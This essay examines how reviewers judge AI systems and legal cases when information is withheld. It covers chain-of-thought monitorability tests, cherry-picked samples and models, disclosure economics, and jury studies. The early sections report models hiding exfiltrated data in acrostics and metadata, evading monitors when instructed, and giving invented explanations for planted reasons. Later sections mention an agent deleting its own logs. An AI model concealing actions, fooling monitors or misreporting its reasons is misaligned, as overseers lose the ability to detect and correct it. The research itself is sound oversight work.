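Researchers can measure what a partial view misses by giving several monitors the same record, withholding a different part from each, and comparing their verdicts with what the model actually did. Baker and colleagues did this for reward hacking. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) describes a broader set of tests that OpenAI later built on the same idea. OpenAI now reports results from these tests when it releases a model.

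### Actions, reasoning, or both

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors on tests in which a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. All three monitors see the task itself. One also reads the chain of thought. An action-only monitor reads the commands, their results and the final answer, but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor reads everything.

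Some tests change one thing about the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to the prompt, and check whether the change affected the answer. Others use problems with very few possible solutions and check which steps the model took. The rest check a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

OpenAI scores the monitors with a measure called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

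g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with misconduct that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it doesn't flag. The g-mean² is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80% of the misconduct and doesn't flag 90% of the innocent runs scores 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0.

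Hints are harder to score, because a model that gets a hint might have found the answer without it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, therefore calculate the minimum share of correct answers that are due to the hint. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts without a hint, and in 80% when the prompt includes the user's guess. At least a quarter of the correct answers (20 of every 80) are then due to the guess, so a good monitor should report its influence in at least a quarter of them. A monitor that reports it in only 10% scores 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

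In OpenAI's tests, monitors that can read a model's reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only its actions, and they generally improve as the reasoning gets longer. The size of the advantage depends on the type of misconduct. Highly destructive actions tend to be incriminating by themselves, but when a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions look much like those of a model that couldn't do better.

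A reviewer who sees only the reasoning can also make mistakes. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model gets the user's consent before taking certain steps. The model sometimes relied on approval that came in a later message, which the monitor reading the reasoning could not see, so the monitor and the grader disagreed.

### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning-only monitor and, at most lengths, with the full-context monitor, but higher with the action-only monitor.

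Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap disappeared for longer reasoning. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A reviewer who saw only the private reasoning could therefore miss an influence that any user could find in the answer.

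Astra's better action-only score is also not always a good sign. In SHADE-Arena, the test with a secret side task, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in a web page's code. OpenAI concludes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the violation but was worse at doing so.

This complicates a proposal in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) that developers report how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone. The difference is a sensible measure of the value of access, but it shrinks both when actions become more revealing and when reasoning becomes less revealing. Both happened with Astra. A developer should publish the two scores as well as the difference. Davies and Bearman propose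 four other indicators, including how readable the reasoning is and how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one of the five.

Google DeepMind describes a milder decline in the monitorability of its own model, Gemini 4 Argon. Davies and Bearman quote its report as calling this "more challenging compared to past models", though the reasoning is still legible and informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the 217-page report, adds that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. OpenAI likewise found that Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to.

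Results from a year earlier were much better. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an AI judge rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer. On hard questions that the models answered correctly, five leading models of the time scored between 97% and 100% on the first measure and between 95% and 99% on the second. These ratings would probably not have exposed Astra's problem with patients' opinions, because a tidy independent argument contains every step the reader needs even if something else influenced the answer.

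One likely reason for the change is that Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure could be too high if the problems had been in the training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. When a model can do this much unwritten reasoning, a reviewer who sees all of its written reasoning may be no better off than a monitor that sees only its actions.

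Press reports have suggested another cause, that Astra passes each word through the same layers several times before writing the next one. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Wang and colleagues tested small open models built this way. When they raised the number of passes from four to eight and told one model to conceal the hint it had used, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. The effects were weaker or different on other kinds of task, and the looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size. The design may contribute, but on this evidence it is not a sufficient explanation.

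Outside testers sometimes had even less to read. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought but not Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when measuring how often references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning.

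### Asking the model afterwards

A reviewer who can't see a model's reasoning could ask the model to explain itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) tested how well this works by planting the true explanation. They asked three openly released models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, the models included the expected name more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that name out. Some insertions gave an extreme reason, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, while others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

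The insertions reduced how often the expected name appeared, to between 7% and 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason. Hao and colleagues then asked the model why the name was missing, and an AI judge checked whether the model gave the planted reason.

| Model | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
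| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually invented something more respectable, such as wanting to represent a variety of scientific fields.

These rates understate how often the models admitted real omissions. Hao and colleagues count 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list with an insertion, which must include lists that contained the expected name after all and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the name in 44% of its lists despite a plausible reason to drop it, so it may have admitted as many as 63% of its real omissions. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

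In this experiment, the reasoning text contained the cause, but the later explanation left it out. A reviewer with only the model's account would have come away with a false answer, when one line of the log gave the correct one. The study is therefore a good argument for giving reviewers access to the reasoning. OpenAI provides better evidence that reasoning can omit a cause, from tests in which Astra's answers shifted and its reasoning did not mention why.

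### Samples that someone else chose

A developer can show every layer of each run and still mislead the reviewer through its choice of runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs. If the reviewer draws 20 runs at random, the probability that all of them are clean is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of producing 20 clean runs in a row, so a clean sample of that size is some evidence against a 5% rate, though not much. A reviewer who started out thinking a 5% rate and a zero rate equally likely would now give the 5% rate a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or about 26%. It would take 59 clean runs to bring the chance of an all-clean sample from a model with a 5% rate below 5%.

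A developer that chooses which 20 runs to show would need to run the model only about 21 times, on average, to collect 20 clean ones, or about 40 times if the model misbehaved half the time. Because the developer can find 20 clean runs in any of these cases, the clean runs are no evidence, and the reviewer should still think the two possibilities equally likely.

The reviewer doesn't know the total number of runs. Seeing 20 clean runs would be reassuring if there were only 21, because at most one could have gone wrong, but it would mean almost nothing if there were 10,000. The reviewer also needs a way to check the total, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did when they traced randomly drawn messages to find out how many transcripts they were missing.

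Random sampling does not help if the developer can repeat the draw. A developer could take random batches of 20 runs, discard any batch containing misconduct, and send the first clean one. If 5% of runs contained misconduct, this would take fewer than three batches on average. Each batch would be random, but the reviewer would see only a clean one. To prevent this, either the reviewer has to draw the sample or the developer has to commit to a single draw before looking at the results.

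Developers can also choose comparisons selectively, even when every number they report is correct. Mowshowitz complains that Google's report on Argon compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

### Cherry-picked models

The developer may have selected the model itself from several candidates. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer could choose among such models to get the outcome it wants, such as rejecting a particular loan applicant.

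The developer could edit a finished model. In many models, the last step multiplies a list of features φ(x), which the model has computed for person x, by a list of adjustable weights. To change one person's score, the developer looks for a change δ in the weights such that

δ · φ(target) = the desired change, and δ · φ(x) = 0 for everyone else whose score an auditor might check

A solution exists if the model is flexible enough, which roughly means it has at least as many adjustable weights as there are people whose predictions must stay the same. Chou and colleagues tried this on four public datasets about credit, income and criminal defendants, and could reverse the decision for every person they examined except one. The models' overall prediction error stayed within 1% of the original.

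The subtler method is to train many models in ordinary, defensible ways and keep the one that gives the desired answer. Its effects are smaller, but it still reversed large fractions of the decisions in the same datasets. It is also much harder to catch, because the chosen model really was trained the way it appears to have been.

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
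| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor with the data and code can retrain the chosen model and get exactly the same result, but that result would not show which other models the developer trained and rejected. This is the same trick as with the random batches, except that the developer selects among models instead of runs. As before, the remedy is for the developer to register its plan for searching among models before it knows what they will predict.

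The problem extends beyond decisions about individuals. In a model that estimated how much climate change had contributed to extreme wildfires in California, both methods could completely reverse the estimated effect. Such estimates may become evidence in lawsuits against companies over their emissions. An existing procedure for reconciling two models that disagree was a weak defence, because it tended to favour the manipulator more often when the manipulator had chosen the opposing model strategically.

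Chou and colleagues assume that developers avoid outright lies because the penalties are too high. They also worked with fairly simple prediction models. Training many versions of a large language model would be much more expensive, but a developer usually has several versions from different stages of training and could send the best-behaved one to the auditor.

### Exchanging access for data and computing power

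Letting the reviewer run more queries solves some of these problems but not others. To work out how many extra queries make up for shallower access, Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks as the auditors and recorded the best result for each combination of resources. Combinations that do equally well form a curve, like a contour line on a map. If the same curve includes an auditor with deep access and few queries and one with shallow access and many queries, a company can offer more queries in place of deeper access without weakening the audit.

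Queries were a good substitute for access when the task was to measure the gap between two groups, because that gap is a difference between averages, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it. They worked poorly for catching swapped answers, because the evidence of a swap is in how an answer relates to the model's internal activity. Access to the model's early layers helped most with that task.

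Goyal and colleagues also had auditors look for lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit, and more data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on, deeper access sometimes stopped helping, but more computing power continued to help. This may be because an auditor with deeper access also finds more patterns specific to the lies it trained on.

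These results give companies and auditors a basis for negotiation, but only for mapped tasks. Mapping a task requires every level of access and the correct answers, and a real auditor has neither. Other auditing methods might also do better with the same resources. More queries cannot replace a record of a one-time event, so if the March agent's log is missing, querying the agent again will not recover what it wrote that day.

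### Assuming the worst

A reviewer who knows that a developer has withheld something, and cannot get it, can only draw a conclusion from the withholding itself. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic argument that this conclusion should be harsh.

Suppose an auditor privately gives each developer's safety record a score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but cannot publish a false one. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing, so they publish. Readers then know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. The average among silent developers falls to 1.5, so those with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so readers who understand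 the process treat silence as a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would have to force developers to disclose anything. But it depends on strong assumptions. Readers must know that the developer has the information and what counts as good news. They must be able to trust whatever the developer publishes. Disclosure must cost nothing, and readers must follow every step of the reasoning.

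The assumption that developers lose nothing by disclosing often fails for AI systems, because disclosure can put trade secrets, privacy or security at risk. Suppose publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 0.75 points. A developer with a 2 gets 1.25 by publishing and 1.5 by staying silent among the 1s and 2s, so it stays silent. Developers with a 3 or more still publish. Silence now implies an average score of 1.5 instead of 1. That is still a bad sign, but assuming a score of 1 would be unfair to the half of silent developers who have a 2.

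Uncertainty about what the developer knows has a similar effect. Idaho's health department disclosed no accuracy tests because it had never run any. A reader who took its silence as proof of a bad result would have been wrong, because there was no result, though they might have been right to think poorly of the department.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends holding unjustified refusals against a company, which fits this analysis fairly well. An auditor can judge from the justification whether disclosure would really have had serious drawbacks.

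### Readers who are not suspicious enough

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Both knew that receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guesses were high.

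Senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones, as the theory predicts, but the unravelling stopped earlier than it predicts. Receivers who heard nothing guessed too high on average, because many did not fully appreciate that a sender with a high number would have revealed it. Senders anticipated this accurately on average, so withholding a low number was a reasonable strategy. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round and could see their mistakes repeatedly.

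The game was played for small sums, without the distrust that a large technology company might attract. But the receivers' task was unusually easy, because they knew that the sender had a number, what the possible numbers were and what the sender wanted. A reviewer of an AI system usually knows less. Reviewers also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped the receivers, since the withheld records may never come out. Outside evaluators who work with the same developers year after year are the most likely to learn, an opportunity that a juror who sits on one case does not have.

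### Jurors and insurance

Jurors often think about what is missing, but they may not ask what its absence implies about the party responsible. Courts generally keep a defendant's liability insurance out of a trial about fault because they fear jurors will be generous with an insurer's money. For *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar studied videotapes of real civil juries deliberating in Arizona. Insurance came up in about 85% of the deliberations.

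Much of the discussion was about the injured person's own insurance. Jurors wondered whether a health insurer had already paid the medical bills, in which case an award might pay for them twice. Many of these exchanges were brief and had no obvious effect on the verdict. But jurors discussed insurance even though it was not mentioned at trial, because they knew from ordinary life that drivers and patients tend to be insured.

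The jurors filled the gap from general knowledge, whereas the receivers in the laboratory had to work out a sender's motives. This may be why the jurors seemed so curious and the receivers so trusting. Relying on general knowledge also means that jurors' guesses could err in either direction. A juror who wrongly assumes that the defendant is insured might award too much, and one who wrongly assumes that the plaintiff's bills are paid might award too little. Experiments on evidence that jurors did hear do not measure these errors, because those jurors know what they are supposed to ignore.

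People reviewing AI systems can fill gaps in what they are shown with general knowledge. In December 2026, a reviewer who had an agent's logs from only the first week of March would probably have heard about other agents that attacked companies or tampered with their own records. When judging the agent on that week, the reviewer might well suppose that something similar happened in the next.

### Telling reviewers not to speculate

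Reviewers who are told not to speculate are being asked to treat a gap as if it meant nothing. This is usually bad advice when the developer created the gap. Suspicion of silence gives a developer with a mediocre record a reason to publish it, and the laboratory receivers were already less suspicious than they should have been. If the company in the March case picked the dates itself, telling reviewers to draw no conclusions from its choice would reward it for picking favourable ones.

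Such a reviewer needs an instruction less than facts about the gap, such as who chose the records, how many others exist, and why the company withheld them. A statement from someone who has seen the rest, like the redaction statement in the Hugging Face report, would be even more useful. With these facts, a reviewer could tell whether they had seen 20 runs out of 21 or 20 out of 10,000, and whether the company withheld the others because they were costly to disclose or because they were embarrassing.

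The instruction makes more sense when a court has excluded the records to keep the trial fair. Jurors can then infer little from the company's silence, since it may have had no choice. A juror could still reason that judges mostly exclude evidence because it would be damaging, but the court has decided that the verdict should not depend on that guess.

Simply forbidding jurors to consider insurance seems a poor way to deal with a question they would naturally ask. Diamond and Vidmar argued that judges should address insurance openly and explain why it should not matter, instead of hoping that nobody would think of it. For example, if the judge will subtract bills that an insurer has paid, telling the jurors so would remove their reason to subtract those bills themselves. The videotapes cannot prove that such an explanation would work, but it would at least answer the jurors' question.

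In the March case, the court might explain that it set the dates because the customer's claim concerns only the first week, and that they don't indicate what happened later. A court could reduce the risk of hinting at later events by giving a similar explanation in every case with a limited period, including those where nothing happened afterwards. An auditor hired by the company could not honestly give that explanation if the company had chosen the dates after reading the logs.

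## Whether jurors and judges can disregard what they have learned

The Arizona jurors who wondered about insurance were guessing at something they had not heard. Psychologists have more often studied people who heard something and were then ordered to ignore it. In a typical experiment, students or other volunteers read about an invented trial and give a verdict.

In 2006, Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 of these studies, with 8,474 participants and 175 statistical tests. According to Sklansky, they found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after an instruction to disregard it, whichever side it favoured, but that the remaining effect was small. They had expected the instructions to do no good or make things worse. A small remaining effect doesn't necessarily mean a low R, because the evidence may have had little effect to begin with.

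Evidence that helped the prosecution kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason for the ruling or said that the police had obtained the evidence illegally. It kept less when the judge called it unreliable, described it as hearsay or said it had no bearing on the case. The effect was also smaller in studies with a general reminder at the end of the trial. But the studies differed in many other ways, so establishing that the reason itself made the difference would take an experiment that changes only the reason.

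### One recording and two reasons to ignore it

In 1997, Kassin and Sommers tested whether 81 mock jurors would disregard inadmissible evidence (described in Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005). The participants read about a weak case against a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. In three of the four versions, the prosecution also had a recording of a telephone call in which he incriminated himself to a friend. The judge admitted the recording in one of these versions, excluded it in another because the police had no warrant, and excluded it in the third because it was too hard to hear.

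| Version of the trial | Voted to convict | Residual influence (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 24% | |
| Recording admitted | 79% | |
| Recording excluded, no warrant | 55% | 0.56 |
| Recording excluded, inaudible | 24% | 0 |

When the judge told jurors to ignore the recording because the police had no warrant, the instruction removed 24 of the 55 percentage points that the recording had added. The missing warrant gave jurors no reason to doubt what they had heard. When the judge instead said that nobody could make out the words, the whole effect disappeared. Because the judge's reason mattered, the 31 points that remained in the warrant case are hard to explain as a simple inability to put a damaging fact out of mind. Many jurors seem to have been willing to drop the recording once they doubted it, but not merely because the police had broken a rule.

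The perfect result for the inaudible recording is weaker evidence that jurors can follow an instruction to disregard than it seems. A sensible juror would give little weight to a recording that nobody can understand, even without an instruction. The judge's explanation changed what the evidence was worth, so the jurors may have been weighing it as usual rather than obeying the instruction.

Each group also had only about 20 people. The 31-point gap that remained after the warrant ruling has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 60 points. For the inaudible recording, the true gap could be as large as 26 points in either direction.

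Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Pickel, jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the legal rule, but they disregarded an earlier conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. Together with the meta-analysis, this suggests that an explanation helps when it makes the evidence seem less informative. Explaining legal policy may only keep jurors thinking about the evidence.

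### Seven cases for judges

Judges often have to ignore evidence that they themselves have excluded, and courts generally presume that they can. Some courts apply the rules of evidence less strictly when a judge decides a case without a jury. Before 2005, only one experiment had tested this presumption. Landsman and Rakos told judges and ordinary adults that a company being sued had made safety improvements after an accident, and that an earlier judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced both groups about equally.

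Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 judges at five training conferences and asked them to decide invented cases. In each case, some judges received only the basic facts, while others also received information they were legally required to disregard. In most of the cases, the judges who received this information first had to rule on whether it was admissible. The right-hand column of the table covers judges who excluded the information themselves or had no right to use it.

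| Information to ignore | Decision | Never saw it | Saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's admission to his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
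| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search found | Held the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement case concerned a teacher who had lost an arm when a delivery truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. Some of them had learned during failed settlement talks that the teacher's lawyer wanted either a low or a high sum, and had read a reminder that this was inadmissible. The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. Deliberate defiance is an unlikely explanation, because the judges would have had to decide that a just award was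 smaller in one version and larger in the other.

In the contract case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. The judges learned of a tape on which he told his lawyer he had been too nervous to ask for the credit, and then ruled on whether the tape was confidential. Of the 24 judges who ruled that it was, only seven then found for him. One judge added a recusal option to the questionnaire and chose it.

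The sexual assault case depended on whether the complainant had consented. The defendant offered testimony that she often got drunk and had rough, casual sex, which closely matched his account of the night. Most of the judges excluded the testimony under an Arizona law protecting complainants, but the judges who excluded it convicted less than half as often as judges who had not read it.

The plaintiff with the old fraud convictions was a mechanic seeking damages for an arm injury. The effect of the convictions was only marginally significant. One judge who excluded them awarded $10 million. Without that award, the average among judges who excluded them would have been about $530,000, and the convictions would appear to have hurt the claim more than the table suggests.

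The sentencing case used the smallest groups. Prosecutors had promised a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine that they would not use what he told them against him. He told them that he had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend had tested it. The prosecutors then used this to ask for a longer sentence. Thirteen of the 15 judges refused the request, but only six of those 13 imposed the minimum of 78 months. In the comparison group, 12 of 13 judges imposed the minimum, and Wistrich and colleagues excluded the other judge, who had gone below it.

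The judges did much better in the last two cases. In one, learning what a police search had found made almost no difference to their decisions. An officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant him a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening, and they had to decide whether he had good enough grounds before the search.

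In the other case, a suspected robber confessed after the police had twice ignored his request for a lawyer. The confession was convincing because he mentioned leaving his mask and gun outside the shop, a detail the police had not told him. All but one of the 54 judges excluded it, and they convicted about as often as judges who did not know about it.

With about 50 judges in each group, these two results can't rule out a moderate influence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups runs from about −14 to +22 percentage points for findings that the search was justified, and from about −12 to +18 percentage points for convictions.

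None of the seven cases allows a proper calculation of R, because no group of judges received the information with permission to use it. The judges who chose to admit it are a rough substitute. Of those who admitted the tape, 25% found for the consultant, and of those who admitted the sexual history, 7.7% convicted. Using these percentages for E gives an R of about 0.9 for the tape and 0.7 for the sexual history. But the percentages come from only 12 and 13 judges, who presumably admitted the evidence because they found it especially relevant. That would exaggerate the full effect of the evidence and make R too low.

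Wistrich and colleagues don't claim to know why the judges succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Both successes involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that judges care much less about confidentiality between lawyer and client. They suggest the chance of an appeal may matter. Higher courts rarely disturb a damages award or a sentence within the normal range, but they might well overturn a conviction or a ruling on a search. Judges may also have a rule of thumb for searches, such as distrusting officers who rely on a vague smell, that saves them from having to estimate what the officer could have foreseen.

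The confession case also allowed a clear method: remove the confession and ask whether the remaining evidence was enough to convict. No comparable method exists for setting damages for the loss of an arm. This contrast in method could explain the difference just as well as the prospect of an appeal does. An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by varying one factor while holding the other constant.

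### Attempts at a better instruction

If people disregard evidence more readily when they doubt it, a lawyer might help by giving them grounds for doubt. Fein and colleagues tried this in 1997 by having a defence lawyer question the motives of whoever had revealed the damaging information. These jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never encountered the information. A judge could not use this method, because judges must appear impartial.

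Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, combined suspicion with three other measures. The judge explained that the evidence, a criminal conviction, was too old to be very relevant. Jurors promised at the start to disregard anything inadmissible, an idea that Steblay and colleagues had listed as promising but largely untested. They also advised future jurors on how to disregard such evidence.

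In the first study, 322 people read about a shooting in a bar, and each received one of the 16 combinations of the four measures. None of the measures, including the promise and the explanation, had a significant effect alone. Only the combination of all four did, raising the share of not-guilty votes to 60%, from about 48% with the judge's instruction alone. But the analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for their number. Even if nothing worked, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

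A second study, with 624 people, compared the full package with an ordinary instruction. The conviction rates were:

- 43.5% when jurors never learned of the old conviction
- 44.7% when they learned of it and nobody objected
- 46.5% when the judge told them to disregard it
- 37.2% when they also received the four measures

These differences are not statistically significant when all four groups are compared. The package did significantly better than the ordinary instruction on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.098).

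The old conviction also raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 points, so there was hardly anything to disregard. The study therefore can't show that the ordinary instruction failed, although Sandberg and colleagues partly interpret it that way. The formula gives an R of 2.5, which is meaningless because the denominator is so small.

The package reduced the conviction rate to about six points below that of jurors who had never heard of the old conviction. Jurors may have overcorrected, but a simpler explanation is that the defence lawyer, as part of the package, argued that the prosecution had brought up the old conviction because its case was weak. That argument is itself a reason to acquit, and it might have persuaded jurors whether or not they disregarded the old conviction. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their measures need much more testing before courts adopt them.

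An instruction can also fail because people don't take it in. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes an experiment in which the judge warned mock jurors about misinformation. The warning did not affect their memory errors or their decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, and 25% did not remember it even when asked directly. Emphasis might help. In a 2008 study by Demaine, which is on Sklansky's list, mock jurors followed an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony, while a separate group did not follow a minimal one.

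### Why the information keeps its influence

Under some explanations for these failures, people try to ignore the information and can't, while under others they don't want to ignore it. A good reason to ignore the information could persuade an unwilling reviewer but would not help one who is trying and failing.

Trying not to think about something can bring it to mind. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, students told not to think of a white bear still thought of one more than once a minute. When they were later free to think of it, the earlier effort made the thought come up more often. Wegner argues that people must keep the forbidden thought available to check whether they are avoiding it. The theory predicts that busy or tired people will do worse. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study in which a heavier mental load made mock jurors more responsive to inadmissible evidence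 on a test of attention.

This is a better explanation of why evidence stays in jurors' minds than of their verdicts. The jurors who heard that the recording was inaudible had as much reason to suppress thoughts of it as those who heard about the missing warrant, but they convicted no more often than jurors who did not know there was a recording.

People may also resist an order because it is an order, which psychologists call reactance. In one study, people who supported an opinion largely reversed their position after being told they had to agree with it. Jurors might similarly see an instruction as interference with their right to decide the case.

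In some trial experiments, instructions to disregard information have backfired. In the 1950s, the University of Chicago's jury project played a recorded car accident case to 30 mock juries. Juries that heard the driver had no insurance awarded an average of $33,000, and those that heard he was insured awarded $37,000. When there was an objection and the judge ordered the jury to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. Taken at face value, these figures give an R of 3.25, but the first group heard that there was no insurance rather than hearing nothing, and each average came from only a few juries. Jurors may have resisted the instruction, or the objection may have drawn their attention to the insurance.

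A 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery seems to support reactance more directly. Jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony when the judge ruled it out, but not when he also admonished them to disregard it. Sklansky points out that the lawyer's objection in this study made no sense. The lawyer claimed that a police stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen of the defendant. The jurors' resistance to a baseless order may therefore be weak evidence of how people respond to a sensible one.

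The simplest reason people don't want to ignore information is that it seems true and relevant. Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt tested this in a non-legal setting in 1994. Students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a ten-point scale. Before rating her, some heard unflattering remarks about her from another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. That student then took the remarks back in one of two ways.

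| What participants heard | Average rating | Residual influence (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No remarks | 9.33 | |
| Unflattering remarks | 6.58 | |
| "I probably shouldn't have told you those things" | 6.71 | 0.95 |
| The remarks were about someone else | 8.09 | 0.45 |

An appeal to propriety removed almost none of the effect, but learning that the remarks were about another person removed about half. The missing warrant and the inaudible recording differed in much the same way. Jurors also seem to use forbidden evidence more when the rest of the case is weak. A 1973 study by Sue and colleagues found that an inadmissible recording swayed jurors in a weak case but had no effect in a strong one.

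Nearly half the effect remained once the students knew that the remarks were about someone else. This is more surprising, because they had no good reason to hold the remarks against the teaching assistant. One explanation is that the remarks had already changed how the students saw her other behaviour.

Early information can affect how people interpret later information. Solomon Asch showed this in 1946 by reading people a list of adjectives describing a person. When the list began with "intelligent", they tended to interpret words such as "impulsive" and "critical" favourably. When it began with "envious", they tended to interpret the same words unfavourably. In the March case, a first-week entry showing that the agent checked who could read its logs might look like routine administration. A reviewer who knows that the agent later deleted its logs might see the check as the first step of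 a plan, and still see it that way after setting the deletions aside.

People also invent explanations for what they are told, and keep believing those explanations after the information is withdrawn. Lee Ross and colleagues gave students a judgement task and told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers then revealed that the scores were fictitious, but the students still expected to do correspondingly well or badly at a real version of the task. Many had already found reasons for their supposed success or failure, and still found them convincing.

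Hindsight bias is one form of the difficulty people have in disregarding what they have learned. Once people know how something turned out, they see the earlier signs as more important and the outcome as easier to foresee. Earlier studies had found this bias in judges who were assessing negligence or predicting the result of an appeal, so judges' good performance in the search case was unexpected. That performance suggests that even a strong and common bias may not affect a decision if people have a settled way of making it.

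### Sklansky's defence of imperfect instructions

Sklansky thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to dismiss instructions to disregard evidence. By a rough count, half of the 33 mock-jury studies he lists report that the instruction failed or backfired, and the rest report that it worked, at least for some jurors or under some conditions. He argues that several flaws common in these studies make instructions look less effective than they are.

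Some studies of instructions to disregard evidence lack a suitable comparison group. They compare jurors who received the instruction only with jurors who never heard the evidence, which can show that the instruction does not work perfectly, but not whether it works at all. Other studies used very poor instructions. In a bank robbery case, the judge told jurors to use the result of an earlier trial only to help decide who had committed the robbery. Jurors could fully obey this instruction and still reason that a man who had committed one crime had probably committed another.

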